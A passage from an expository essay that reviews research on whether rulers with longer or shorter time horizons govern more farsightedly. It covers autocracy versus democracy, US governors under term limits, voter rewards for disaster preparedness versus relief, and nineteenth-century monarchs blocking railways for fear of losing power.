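| Controls selected by LASSO | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Millemaci and colleagues report a democratic advantage of more than 0.85 standard deviations in every decade. The estimates in the middle row are all above that figure, but the LASSO estimates fall below it in the 1990s and 2000s. All of these estimates show a large advantage.

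Hardly any autocracies score very high on the index, so the average does not seem to hide many exceptionally farsighted autocrats. In the 2010s Singapore was the only autocracy in the top twenty, in twentieth place, and Paraguay was the only democracy in the bottom twenty. For any given score, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeds it. Growth rates do vary much more among autocracies, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 1.8 among democracies, and some of the fastest-growing countries have been autocracies. If benevolent rulers explained those successes, more autocracies should have very high scores. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocrats probably comes from the regime's self-interest, which is close to what Olson would have said.

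One objection is that democracies were bound to score well, because giving reasons and respecting counterarguments are part of democracy. Millemaci and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the ratings for spending, education and health. Most results held, but the narrower index no longer predicted public investment.

The conditions that produce farsighted government may also have helped countries to become democracies. To address this problem, Millemaci and colleagues used two historical influences on political systems: how much farmland suits irrigation, which is associated with autocracy, and exposure to the medieval Church, which is associated with democracy. The estimated advantage of democracies was usually larger with this method. But irrigation was a weak predictor of democracy, and either influence might have affected government in other ways. The researchers say only that their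 results shift the burden of proof towards people who believe that autocrats often govern for the long term.

Their index also cannot separate patience from goodwill, so a ruler who plans decades ahead for his own family's benefit could score badly. An earlier version of the work described its subject as long-term orientation alone, but they changed this because patience and goodwill were too hard to tell apart in the data. They also did not compare autocrats in their second year with those in their twentieth, so their results are more informative about political systems than about tenure.

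### Years served and years expected

If long tenure and good government are linked, the tenure could be the result rather than the cause. Burke found that growth helps leaders stay in power, so a ruler whose country grows by luck may last long enough to seem competent. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and found that autocrats with above-average growth were no more common than chance would predict. Growth in the five or ten years after these autocrats took power was much the same as before, so most of them seem to have inherited it. Autocrats with below-average growth were more common than chance would predict, and growth fell after they took power.

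Clague and colleagues looked for reverse causation in their results. If secure property rights kept autocrats in office, property rights this year should be more closely related to tenure next year than to tenure last year. They found no clear difference. They also tried to predict each autocrat's tenure from his age on taking power and his predecessor's tenure, neither of which his policies could have changed. These two factors predicted tenure poorly, and only two of the six resulting estimates were statistically significant, one of them in the wrong direction.

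Falling coup risk is also weaker evidence of growing security than it appears. Suppose that half of all new autocrats face a 60% chance of overthrow every year and the other half face 4%. The average risk is 32% in the first year. The weaker rulers soon fall, so the average among the survivors drops to about 20% in the second year and 8% in the fourth. No ruler in this example has become safer or gained a reason to look further ahead, but the average risk falls much as it does in the real record of coup attempts.

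Clague and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by accounting for how long each autocrat eventually lasted. Years served still had the expected effect on five of the six measures, though the effect was statistically clear for only three. Some autocrats probably become more secure with time, but the coup figures cannot show how many.

Mobutu's case illustrates how the time a leader serves can differ from the time he expected to serve. In 1977, twelve years into his rule, his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for their own use, according to Rizio and Skali. He ruled for another twenty years. We can't tell from the length of his rule alone whether he expected to fall much sooner or found that plunder paid for the support that kept him in office.

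A convincing test would vary only how long rulers expect to stay in power. Jones and Olken (discussed by Rizio and Skali, and by Millemaci and colleagues) studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did. This is good evidence that individual autocrats matter, but a new ruler differs from the old one in much more than his time horizon. Legal term limits come closer to the ideal test because rulers know in advance when they must leave.

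These results are also hard to apply to catastrophes, because rare disasters leave researchers with too few cases to compare. Suppose researchers follow 50 countries for 50 years, and each country has a 1% chance of a particular disaster every year. They would expect about 25 disasters. If half the rulers took precautions that halved the risk, their countries would suffer about six disasters and the others about twelve or thirteen. Chance could easily hide or produce a gap of that size.

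The closest evidence concerns economic collapse. Imam and Temple, cited by Millemaci and colleagues, found that autocracies are more likely than democracies to suffer severe and prolonged falls in output. But such collapses are common enough to study and often result from a government's own policies, so a ruler's record on them is weak evidence of whether he would pay to prevent a disaster that his country has never experienced.

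## US governors who cannot run again

Most US states limit how long a governor may serve, so their governors know in advance when they must leave, unlike the leaders in the studies of autocrats. Fowler (2024) counts 36 such states in *Term Limits*. The usual limit is two terms, and only Virginia stops at one. A governor in a final term is a lame duck, meaning an office-holder who cannot or will not stand again and whose departure date is known. Other governors of the same state serve under much the same laws but can stand again.

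A governor who cannot run again gives no weight to a loss that would come after her term and affect her only if she were still in office, while one who may win re-election gives it some. Besley and Case (1995) argued in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* that comparing the two groups therefore shows how politicians with different discount rates behave.

A term limit shortens a governor's horizon, but it also leaves the governor with much less reason to please voters, whatever they want. If policy changes in the final term, the governor may have stopped caring either about later years or about what voters think.

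### Shirking or freedom

Most research on term limits starts from the suspicion that lame ducks shirk. Fowler compares them to a chief executive who knows the company will fire her at the end of the year, however well it does. On this view, a governor who has nothing to gain from another election will work less hard, be more open to corruption and follow her own preferences instead of the public's.

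The opposite prediction starts from the observation that voters often reward the wrong things. They see security checks at airports but not the intelligence work that may stop more attacks. They notice a cash payment at once, while pension reform and environmental regulation may take years to show any benefit. A governor who needs votes therefore has a reason to neglect such long-term work, while a lame duck is free to do it. Fowler accepts the logic but doubts that lame ducks will use their freedom this way. They might do less of everything, or choose the policies that suit them best.

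### Taxes, spending and state income

Besley and Case studied governors from 1950 to 1986. *Accountability, Selection, and Term Limits* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2006) reports that in the 48 contiguous states, spending was $14 per head higher and taxes were $7 per head higher (in 1982 dollars) when the governor could not run again. These differences were only 1–2%. The effect on total taxes narrowly missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance, but the effects on sales and income taxes met it.

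Besley and Case found that taxes and spending responded to the term limit when a Democrat held office. The difference between parties suggests that lame ducks did not simply stop trying. Democratic governors may have wanted to spend more all along and held back only while they could run again. The totals don't show whether the extra money went to friends or to unpopular but necessary work. State income was lower when the limit applied, which gives reason to doubt that voters gained, at least while the governor was in office.

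When Besley and Case later extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded. They suspected that their analysis had left something out, which Alt and colleagues think was the difference between one-term and two-term limits. At the start of the period, 70% of lame ducks were in their first term, because many states allowed only one. By the end, 5% were. Almost every lame duck had by then won re-election, so voters had presumably already removed some of the worst governors.

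### Separating effort from ability

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) tests this explanation. In its model, an incompetent governor always fails, while a competent one always succeeds with effort and sometimes without it. Suppose that half of all candidates are competent and that a competent governor who makes no effort succeeds 60% of the time.

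Under a one-term limit, governors have no electoral reason to try, so they succeed 30% of the time (half of 60%). If the state allows a second term, competent governors try in their first, and the first-term success rate rises to 50%. Voters then re-elect only the governors who succeeded, so all second-term governors are competent. They no longer try, but they still succeed 60% of the time. Second-term governors can therefore do better on average than first-term governors, even though they make less effort.

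Alt and colleagues looked for both effects in 14 states that switched from one-term to two-term limits, using data from 1950 to 2000. They measured the effect of facing another election by comparing first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. They measured the effect of ability and experience by comparing second-term lame ducks with first-term ones. The table shows how each group differed from governors whose state allowed them only one term. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

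| Measure | First term, can run again | Second term, cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per head | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| Taxes per head | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 5.8 basis points lower | 6.8 basis points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not statistically clear) |

The two columns are nearly equal, which explains why the original effect faded. Losing the chance of re-election raises spending by about 5%, but the lame duck's greater ability offsets most of the rise, so under a two-term limit a lame duck spends less than 1% more than a first-term governor. The team's 2006 draft also compared states with two-term limits to states with none, and found that taxes and spending were higher under second-term lame ducks than under second-term governors who could run again.

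Lower spending isn't necessarily better government, as Fowler points out, and a cautious governor might spend more on prevention. Borrowing costs are more useful for judging how governors treat the future. Alt and colleagues used the interest rates on 20-year state bonds, whose lenders care whether the state can repay them long after the governor has gone. Investors demanded higher rates from states whose governor was limited to one term. The gap was small, at six basis points, or $600,000 a year on $1 billion of debt. It may reflect how well the state was being run at the time as well as what investors expected later.

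States may have changed their term limits because of the governor they had. Some let the sitting governor run again, and most of those governors won, which suggests that they were unusually popular. When Alt and colleagues left out governors who were in office when the limits changed, the gaps in borrowing costs rose to about 14 basis points and the gaps in growth also widened.

A harder problem is that better candidates may run when a state allows two terms instead of one, which would make governors who could run again look more diligent than they were. Candidates' political experience rose by just under two years after states switched from one term to two, a change small enough to be due to chance.

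### Environmental spending and what voters want

In *How Elections Matter* (2006), List and Sturm studied an issue that most voters ignore but a few care about intensely. A governor who privately doesn't care about forests may protect them to win the votes of environmentalists, and one who does care may neglect them to win over people who dislike regulation. In the model, a governor acts against her own view when

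p × V > c

Here p is how much the compromise raises her chance of re-election, V is the value to her today of another term, and c is the value she loses by acting against her own view. If another term is worth 100 units and the compromise raises her chance of winning by five percentage points, she will compromise if she loses less than 5 units by doing so. In a final term p is zero, so she follows her own view. She should also follow it if she is so popular that a few votes cannot change the result.

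The model predicts that some governors in states with many environmentalists will cut environmental spending in their final term, because they have been spending more than they would like. In states with few environmentalists, some governors have been spending less than they would like and will spend more in their final term.

To test this, List and Sturm added up what the 48 contiguous states spent on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources from 1970 to 2000. The average was about $27 per head in early-1980s prices, or 1.8% of general spending. They measured the strength of environmentalists by the share of residents who belonged to Greenpeace, the Sierra Club or the National Wildlife Federation in 1987. That share ranged from just over 2% in Vermont to 0.25% in Mississippi. They called the eight states with the largest shares green and the rest brown.

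| Change in environmental spending when the governor cannot run again | Brown states | Green states |
|---|---|---|
| All elections | up about 4% | down about 6% |
| Where the last election was very close | up about 9% | down about 20% |

The difference disappeared for governors who had won about 70% of the vote in brown states, or about 65% in green ones. Most of the change came from moving money within the budget rather than raising or cutting the total. A governor can probably shift a few million dollars between departments more easily than raise taxes, which may explain why the change was so much bigger than the 1–2% changes that Besley and Case found in total spending.

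The result for brown states is fairly solid. It held when List and Sturm changed the controls, the years and the measure of how close the election was. They also found similar patterns in health spending and in an index of what environmental rules cost businesses. The pattern in sulphur dioxide emissions was statistically clear only after 1975.

The result for green states depends on much less evidence. List and Sturm report that four of the eight green states (Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont) had no effective term limit in the period. The estimate therefore relies on lame ducks in California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon, and the first two passed their limits only in 1990. When List and Sturm counted ten states as green instead of eight, the difference between green and brown states was no longer statistically clear.

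Even so, the spending increase in brown states is hard to explain by short horizons alone. Forests and parks last a long time, so a governor who ignored everything after her departure would have little reason to spend more on them in her final term. These governors seem to have suppressed their own views to get re-elected. If so, whether a lame duck protects the environment depends on what she believes and on what voters had been pushing her to do.

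### Effort and corruption

Studies of personal effort and honesty give more support to the shirking prediction. Fouirnaies and Hall, whose work Fowler summarises, studied state legislators instead of governors. Many legislators can serve three or more terms, so the researchers could compare the same person before and during the final term. That comparison avoids the problem that people who reach a final term may be more capable than those who don't. In their final term, legislators introduced fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes.

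The changes were modest. Legislators in their final term missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with about 10% otherwise, and introduced about 6% fewer bills. Fouirnaies and Hall could not tell what the legislators did with the extra time. Some may have worked less, and others may have helped constituents in ways that leave no public record.

They also found no general shift in how lame ducks voted on issues such as taxes, guns or the environment. This could mean that legislators had been voting as they wished all along. It could also mean that some legislators shifted in opposite directions and offset each other in the average, as green and brown states would if List and Sturm's data were averaged across them.

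Outside the United States, Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms. Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who could run again were less corrupt on average than those who could not, as Alt and colleagues report. The result is consistent with Olson's argument about rulers who expect to leave soon, since a mayor in a final term has a last chance to steal and does not face reelection. If voters remove some corrupt mayors after one term, second-term mayors should be more honest than average, so a simple comparison would understate how much being unable to run again encourages corruption.

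Corruption is an unusually clear case because almost no voter wants it, so the public gains when the threat of losing an election stops a mayor from stealing. The threat is less helpful when voters oppose something that would benefit them.

### How a two-term limit could help voters

Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can improve government even before the final term. The limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide what they want. Voters can then learn which politicians share their preferences and vote the others out.

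Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all governors are honest and half are biased towards road contractors. An honest governor wants to spend more on roads only when they are failing, which happens in one term out of three. A biased governor always wants to spend more. Voters can't judge the state of the roads, so they treat extra spending as a sign of bias and vote out any governor who spends more.

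If governors can hope to serve many more terms, both honest and biased governors may never spend more. Failing roads then go unrepaired, so policy is wrong in a third of all terms, and voters never find out who is biased. Under a two-term limit, governors have only one more term to gain, which may be too little to make them act against their views. Biased governors then waste money in their first term whenever the roads are sound. Policy is still wrong in a third of first terms, but voters can see who spent the money and vote them out. Every governor who reaches a second term is honest and repairs the roads when they need it.

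The two-term limit has drawbacks. Some honest governors lose office for repairing roads that really were failing, and voters have to give up a good governor after two terms. A one-term limit would be worse in this example, because voters would learn who was biased but could never re-elect an honest governor.

Spending on a hidden danger can put a governor in the same position as repairing the roads, because voters who cannot see the danger may suspect that she is wasting money. If Smart and Sturm are right, making office less valuable could lead her to act on what she knows. But it would also free a governor who thinks the danger is imaginary to ignore it.

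### Two-year and four-year terms

Several states have also changed the length of a governor's term. This comes closer to a test of time horizons, because a governor with a four-year term has longer before the next election but still has to face it. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, used data from 1937 to 2008 to study 21 states that lengthened the term from two years to four.

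The change reduced both spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, which Cipullo and colleagues approximated with state personal income. Most of the spending cut came from current spending, which pays for day-to-day costs. They say this fits the idea that a longer term encourages governors to favour long-term investment over short-lived policies. That is a generous reading, since a governor can cut day-to-day spending without investing more.

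The effect of the longer term came mainly from governors who could run again. Lame ducks had the extra time in office too, which suggests that time alone was not enough to make governors more far-sighted. The effect was also stronger where recent elections had been close, and where more households had owned a radio in 1930 and so could follow what the government was doing. In election years, states with two-year and four-year terms had similar budgets. The longer term seems to have mattered because it gave governors more years away from an election and made re-election worth more.

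Longer terms also changed who ran for governor. Candidates after the reform were more likely to have a college degree and had more political experience. This strengthens the earlier worry about one-term limits, because the chance to stay in office longer may attract better candidates. Cipullo and colleagues therefore cannot attribute all of the change to the incentives of people who would have become governor anyway.

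### Precautions that voters reward or punish

List and Sturm's rule can also describe a decision about a distant danger. Suppose a flood wall would annoy voters enough to reduce a governor's chance of re-election by five percentage points. If another term is worth 100 units to her, building the wall while she can still run means an expected loss of 5 units. A governor who values the valley's safety at 3 units will build the wall in her last term but not in her first. One who values it at 8 units will build it in either term, and one who doesn't care about the valley has no reason to build it.

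If voters would reward the wall instead, the indifferent governor will build it only while she can run again. A term limit therefore removes the reward for some precautions and the penalty for others. It does not change a leader's personal stake in the valley, so it does not by itself make her careless about the future.

None of these studies measured whether governors prevented disasters. Most outcomes they measured, such as taxes, growth and missed votes, appear within a year or two, often while the governor is still in office. Many lame ducks still care about elections, because they want to run for another office or help their party keep the one they are leaving. A US president in a second term has no higher office to seek, so evidence from governors may understate how free a president is to follow personal views. A closer test would compare how much lame ducks and other governors of the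 same state spend on levees or emergency medical supplies before anyone knows whether the levees or supplies will be needed.

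## Disaster preparedness and what voters reward

A governor may refuse to build a flood wall because she is thinking only of her remaining years in office, or because she expects voters to give her no credit for it. If short tenure is the problem, leaders who stay longer should prepare better. But if voters are the problem, even a leader who expects another twenty years in office might not build the wall, because she has to win elections to stay. Natural disasters help separate the two explanations because elections don't affect when they happen, and governments record what they spend before and after each one.

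### Relief and preparedness in US counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, as relief. Preparedness included flood control, emergency training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Disasters caused about $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops.

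The comparison shows whether the president's party did better than usual in a county, allowing for national swings, when the county had received more money in the three years before the election. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote, at about $27,000 per extra vote. The same increase in preparedness spending brought no measurable gain, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1. Voters may therefore have ignored preparedness or mildly punished it, but they are unlikely to have rewarded it much.

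Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Voters gave no reward even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which is evidence against the idea that credit for slow projects goes to whoever is in office when they finish. Short memories don't seem to be the reason either, since relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones.

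Disaster relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to tell whether voters would reward prevention that paid them directly.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, meaning that voters don't reward spending on protection until the harm has happened. Longer tenure would not necessarily solve this, because preparedness spending from the previous election cycle did not help the president's party even where a disaster followed. However, the party in power had sometimes changed since the money was spent.

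### How a dollar came to be worth fifteen

Voters' indifference to preparedness matters because preparedness appears to work. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in the preparedness money a county received over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. They controlled for earlier damage, because counties often prepare after an unusually bad disaster and would probably have had a quieter few years anyway.

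They then converted these percentages into dollars. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the average damage in a cycle ($47 billion) was $49.4 million. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent, within a single four-year cycle.

A levee also prevents damage in later cycles, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, which come to about 26% and 17% over four years. The value today of each cycle's saving is therefore the previous one divided by 1.26 × 1.17, or about 1.47. The savings are worth $5.00, then $3.39, then $2.30 and so on. Added together, they come to

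$7.37 ÷ (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15

The margin of error on the 0.105% figure implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less. But the estimate covers only damage to property and crops, not any lives saved. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives experts' estimates of $4 to $15 per dollar. Preparedness would be a good investment even at the low end of either range.

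### How long gratitude and fear last

If voters quickly forget what a government did for them, it has little reason to do anything whose benefits come late. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller 2011) measured how quickly voters forgot the government's help after the Elbe flooded eastern Germany in August 2002. A federal election was about a month away, and most observers expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. His government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. Many victims had received money before they voted.

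Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the 29 electoral districts affected by the flood with the other 270. Support for the Social Democrats had moved almost identically in both groups between 1994 and 1998. In 2002 the flood response raised the party's support by about 7 percentage points in the affected districts. About 2 points of that gain remained in 2005, and by 2009 the remaining gain was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

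So voters can reward a policy at more than one election. But Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their result as an upper limit, because the aid was unusually large, visible and close to an election. It was also relief rather than prevention. If about a quarter of the gratitude remains after three years and it keeps fading at the same rate, roughly 37% a year, only about 1% would be left after ten. Even a leader who expects to govern for decades would therefore get little lasting credit for protection against a once-in-fifty-years flood.

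Public concern about disasters also fades. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. Healy and Malhotra report that the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which probably explains some of the fall.

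### Why patient voters might refuse to pay

Voters who care about the future may still have good reason to distrust a leader who spends heavily on prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model an election in which only politicians know their own motives. Voters in the model are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, but they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

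This could happen for the same reason as in the earlier example of road repairs, where voters took extra spending as a sign of bias. Suppose one politician in five is corrupt and will always launch a large prevention programme to enrich friends. Honest politicians want one only when the danger is serious, which happens a quarter of the time. Out of 100 politicians, all 20 corrupt ones and 20 of the 80 honest ones would launch a programme. Voters who can't judge the danger therefore see a 50% chance that anyone who launches one is corrupt. An untested challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so they prefer the challenger.

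Honest incumbents then spend little even when the danger is serious, and voters keep them because they are probably honest and a replacement would face the same pressure. Voters need a way to check where the money goes, and making them more patient would not solve this problem.

In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline tested this kind of distrust with a laboratory game. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, students played in groups of five for real money. Students playing citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, while those playing leaders knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When leaders stood to profit from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

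Andrews told UConn Today about a small-town mayor in Oklahoma who had asked for disaster-prevention money without a detailed plan and embezzled $4 million. She suspects voters would be more trusting if officials committed the money to particular uses in advance. The game supports one part of Gailmard and Patty's argument, that people withhold money when they suspect a leader's motives, but it does not show that voters remove honest leaders who prepare for real dangers.

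### What Americans say in surveys and referendums

Surveys suggest that voters value prevention more than the election results imply. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans before the Covid-19 pandemic to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent only about 3% of its combined preparedness and relief money on preparedness.

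More patient people gave about two percentage points more to preparedness than others, but people who had lived through disasters did not give more. A group told that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more than the group that was not told this.

Respondents were more resistant to a specific project, a dam that would cost $2 million and prevent about $20 million of damage from a flood that comes once every ten years. On average the dam would pay for itself in a year, but more than 30% opposed it or were indifferent.

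*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters are myopic more directly. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% prioritised prevention and 20% prioritised relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

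This is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but both results could be right. Survey respondents were told what the governor had spent, while real voters may never hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information may be one reason prevention wins so few votes in real elections. Respondents were also told that the money went to prevention, which removed the suspicion central to Gailmard and Patty's model. And they did not have to weigh the governor's record against a rival, a party or the state of the economy.

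When Gilens and colleagues asked about pandemics in 2021, majorities even of Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government or experts said that the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19. Majorities of these groups also wanted pandemic prevention to take priority over relief. In a second survey in 2023, support for spending on prevention was almost the same for public health disasters as for natural ones. But overall support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points since 2021, compared with 3.0 points for relief. It is easier to support preparing for a pandemic after one has happened, and these answers do not show that a politician who prepared before 2020 would have gained votes.

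Referendums give some evidence of how people vote on prevention itself. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures devoted to natural disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but they count against the idea that voters usually reject it. A referendum also makes voters notice a measure they might otherwise never hear about.

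Politicians may misjudge what voters want. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators typically think voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the governor experiment, says officials who fear a backlash are wrong. He adds that the spending should not be wasteful, the project should have bipartisan support, and officials should explain why it is needed. Many precautions would fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

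### Presidents who could not run again

An elected leader has a reason to neglect prevention even if voters merely overlook it, because the same money could win votes if spent on relief. By Healy and Malhotra's averages, moving $27 million from relief to preparedness would lose the president's party about 1,000 votes and prevent about $400 million of damage. A president who can't run again has less reason to worry about those votes, and so is freer to choose preparedness.

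Healy and Malhotra did not test whether such presidents spend more on preparedness, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The table gives federal spending per head, in 2008 dollars, over the three financial years before each election. The last column adds grants to fire departments, most of which were for responding to terrorism.

| Election | Could the president run again? | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness with fire grants |
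|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | No (Reagan) | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | Yes (George H. W. Bush) | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | Yes (Clinton) | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | No (Clinton) | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | Yes (George W. Bush) | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Without the fire grants, preparedness spending was highest in the two periods when the president could not run again. This fits the prediction, but five elections are very weak evidence. Congress also shapes the budget, and the attacks of September 2001 turned attention from natural disasters to terrorism. With the fire grants included, spending was highest under a president who was seeking re-election.

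The estimate of $27,000 per vote is based on results for the president's party, including in 1988 and 2000, when the president was not running. A lame-duck president who wants the party to keep the White House therefore still has some reason to prefer relief to preparedness.

Freedom from voters helps only a leader who wants to prevent disasters and has a government able to do it. Bussell argues in *Shocks and Politics* (2025) that governments prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. The leader's successor also has to continue the work. During Clinton's final term, the federal emergency agency began Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in the counties involved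 than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain the gap. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

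## Rulers who blocked railways and factories

Elected leaders may neglect a precaution because it wins no votes. Monarchs don't need votes and can block a technology by refusing to license it. Some held back railways and factories in the nineteenth century, more from fear of revolution than concern for public safety. When promoters asked Emperor Francis I of Austria to approve a steam railway, he refused "lest revolution might come into the country".

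Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this motive the political replacement effect, a ruler's fear that a new technology will make losing power more likely. They use it to explain why Austria and Russia industrialised late, while rulers in Britain, Germany and eventually Japan let factories spread. Robinson's earlier model, in which roads help a ruler's opponents, relies on a similar fear, but the 2006 model also predicts which rulers will act on it.

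### What a ruler gains and risks

The ruler in the model lives off taxes, and his subjects can replace him. A new technology costs nothing and raises output, so it would raise his tax revenue for as long as he stays. People are less likely to remove a ruler who has made them richer, but the upheaval also weakens whatever advantage he has over a challenger. He allows the technology if

G × a ≥ b

Here G is the factor by which the technology raises output (1.1 for a 10% rise), a is the ruler's chance of keeping power if he allows the technology, and b is his chance if he blocks it. A ruler who loses power gets nothing.

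A technology could weaken a ruler by enriching merchants and factory owners, who then spend their money on winning power. It could also make it harder to predict where a revolt will start. A ruler with 10,000 soldiers who knows that only two of his ten provinces are rebellious can put 5,000 in each of those two. If new factories could bring unrest to any province, he has only 1,000 for each. Finally, a ruler who was good at governing the old economy may be bad at governing the new one.

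In principle, the people who gain from a railway could pay the ruler to accept it. But if he then loses power, he can't make them keep paying, so he has no reason to trust their promise. Acemoglu and Robinson think the threat of losing power matters more to rulers than any direct economic loss, because a ruler who keeps power can tax the people who gain to recover his losses.

### Why blocking is most likely in the middle

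Suppose a technology raises output by 10%, increasing the value of power to the ruler from 100 to 110, and the upheaval it causes halves his advantage over a challenger. A ruler with no advantage has an even chance of staying in power if he allows the technology, but his chance is 10 percentage points lower if he blocks it, because a challenger would introduce it.

| Ruler's advantage before the change | Chance of keeping power if he blocks | Chance if he allows | Expected value if he blocks | Expected value if he allows |
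|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 20 points | 60% | 60% | 60 | 66 |
| 40 points | 80% | 70% | 80 | 77 |
| 60 points | 100% | 80% | 100 | 88 |
| 100 points | 100% | 100% | 100 | 110 |

Rulers with little or no advantage allow the technology because they would probably fall without it. The ruler with a 100-point advantage allows it because nothing can remove him. Those with advantages of 40 and 60 points block it, even though the ruler with 60 points is completely safe as long as nothing changes. A ruler who is secure today therefore welcomes a technology only if he also expects to be secure after it arrives.

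Unlike in Robinson's earlier model, patience makes no difference here. The extra taxes and the danger of losing them lie in the future, so discounting reduces both equally and the discount factor cancels out.

Acemoglu and Robinson then add rewards of office that do not grow with technology, such as income from land worked by serfs. Suppose a ruler has a 70% chance of keeping power if he blocks a technology and a 65% chance if he allows it, and that taxes are worth 100 without the technology and 110 with it. If taxes are his only reward, he allows it, because 65% of 110 is 71.5 and 70% of 100 is 70. If power also brings him estates worth 100, he blocks it, because 65% of 210 is 136.5 and 70% of 200 is 140. A small political risk can therefore be enough to make a ruler block a technology when he has a lot to lose. Once land rents are included, their formula implies that a more patient ruler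 is more willing to allow a technology, because taxes can grow with each later innovation while the rents stay the same.

A foreign threat has the opposite effect. Suppose the ruler with a 40-point advantage learns that a stronger neighbour may invade, and that his chance of escaping conquest is 80% with the old technology and 88% with the new. Blocking the new technology is now worth 64 to him (80% of 80) and allowing it is worth about 68 (88% of 77), so he allows it, although he would have blocked it without the threat.

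### Austria under Francis I

After the French Revolution, senior Austrian officials and the young Emperor Francis feared that factories would create a working class that spread revolutionary ideas. They opposed large enterprises and tried to keep people on the land. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Austria did not get its first railway until Francis died in 1835, and Prince Metternich's government then kept the same policies. The state freed the peasants from their feudal obligations and promoted industry vigorously only after the revolutions of 1848.

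Francis's refusal is good evidence that a ruler could block a railway for political reasons, but the claim about Metternich is doubtful. According to History of Railroad's *Second Railway in Continental Europe*, the banker Salomon Rothschild financed Austria's first steam railway, whose first stretch dates to 1837. The line reached Brünn (now Brno) in 1839 and Oderberg (now Bohumín) in 1847. Most of this happened while Metternich was in office, so the ban seems to have depended more on the emperor than on the regime.

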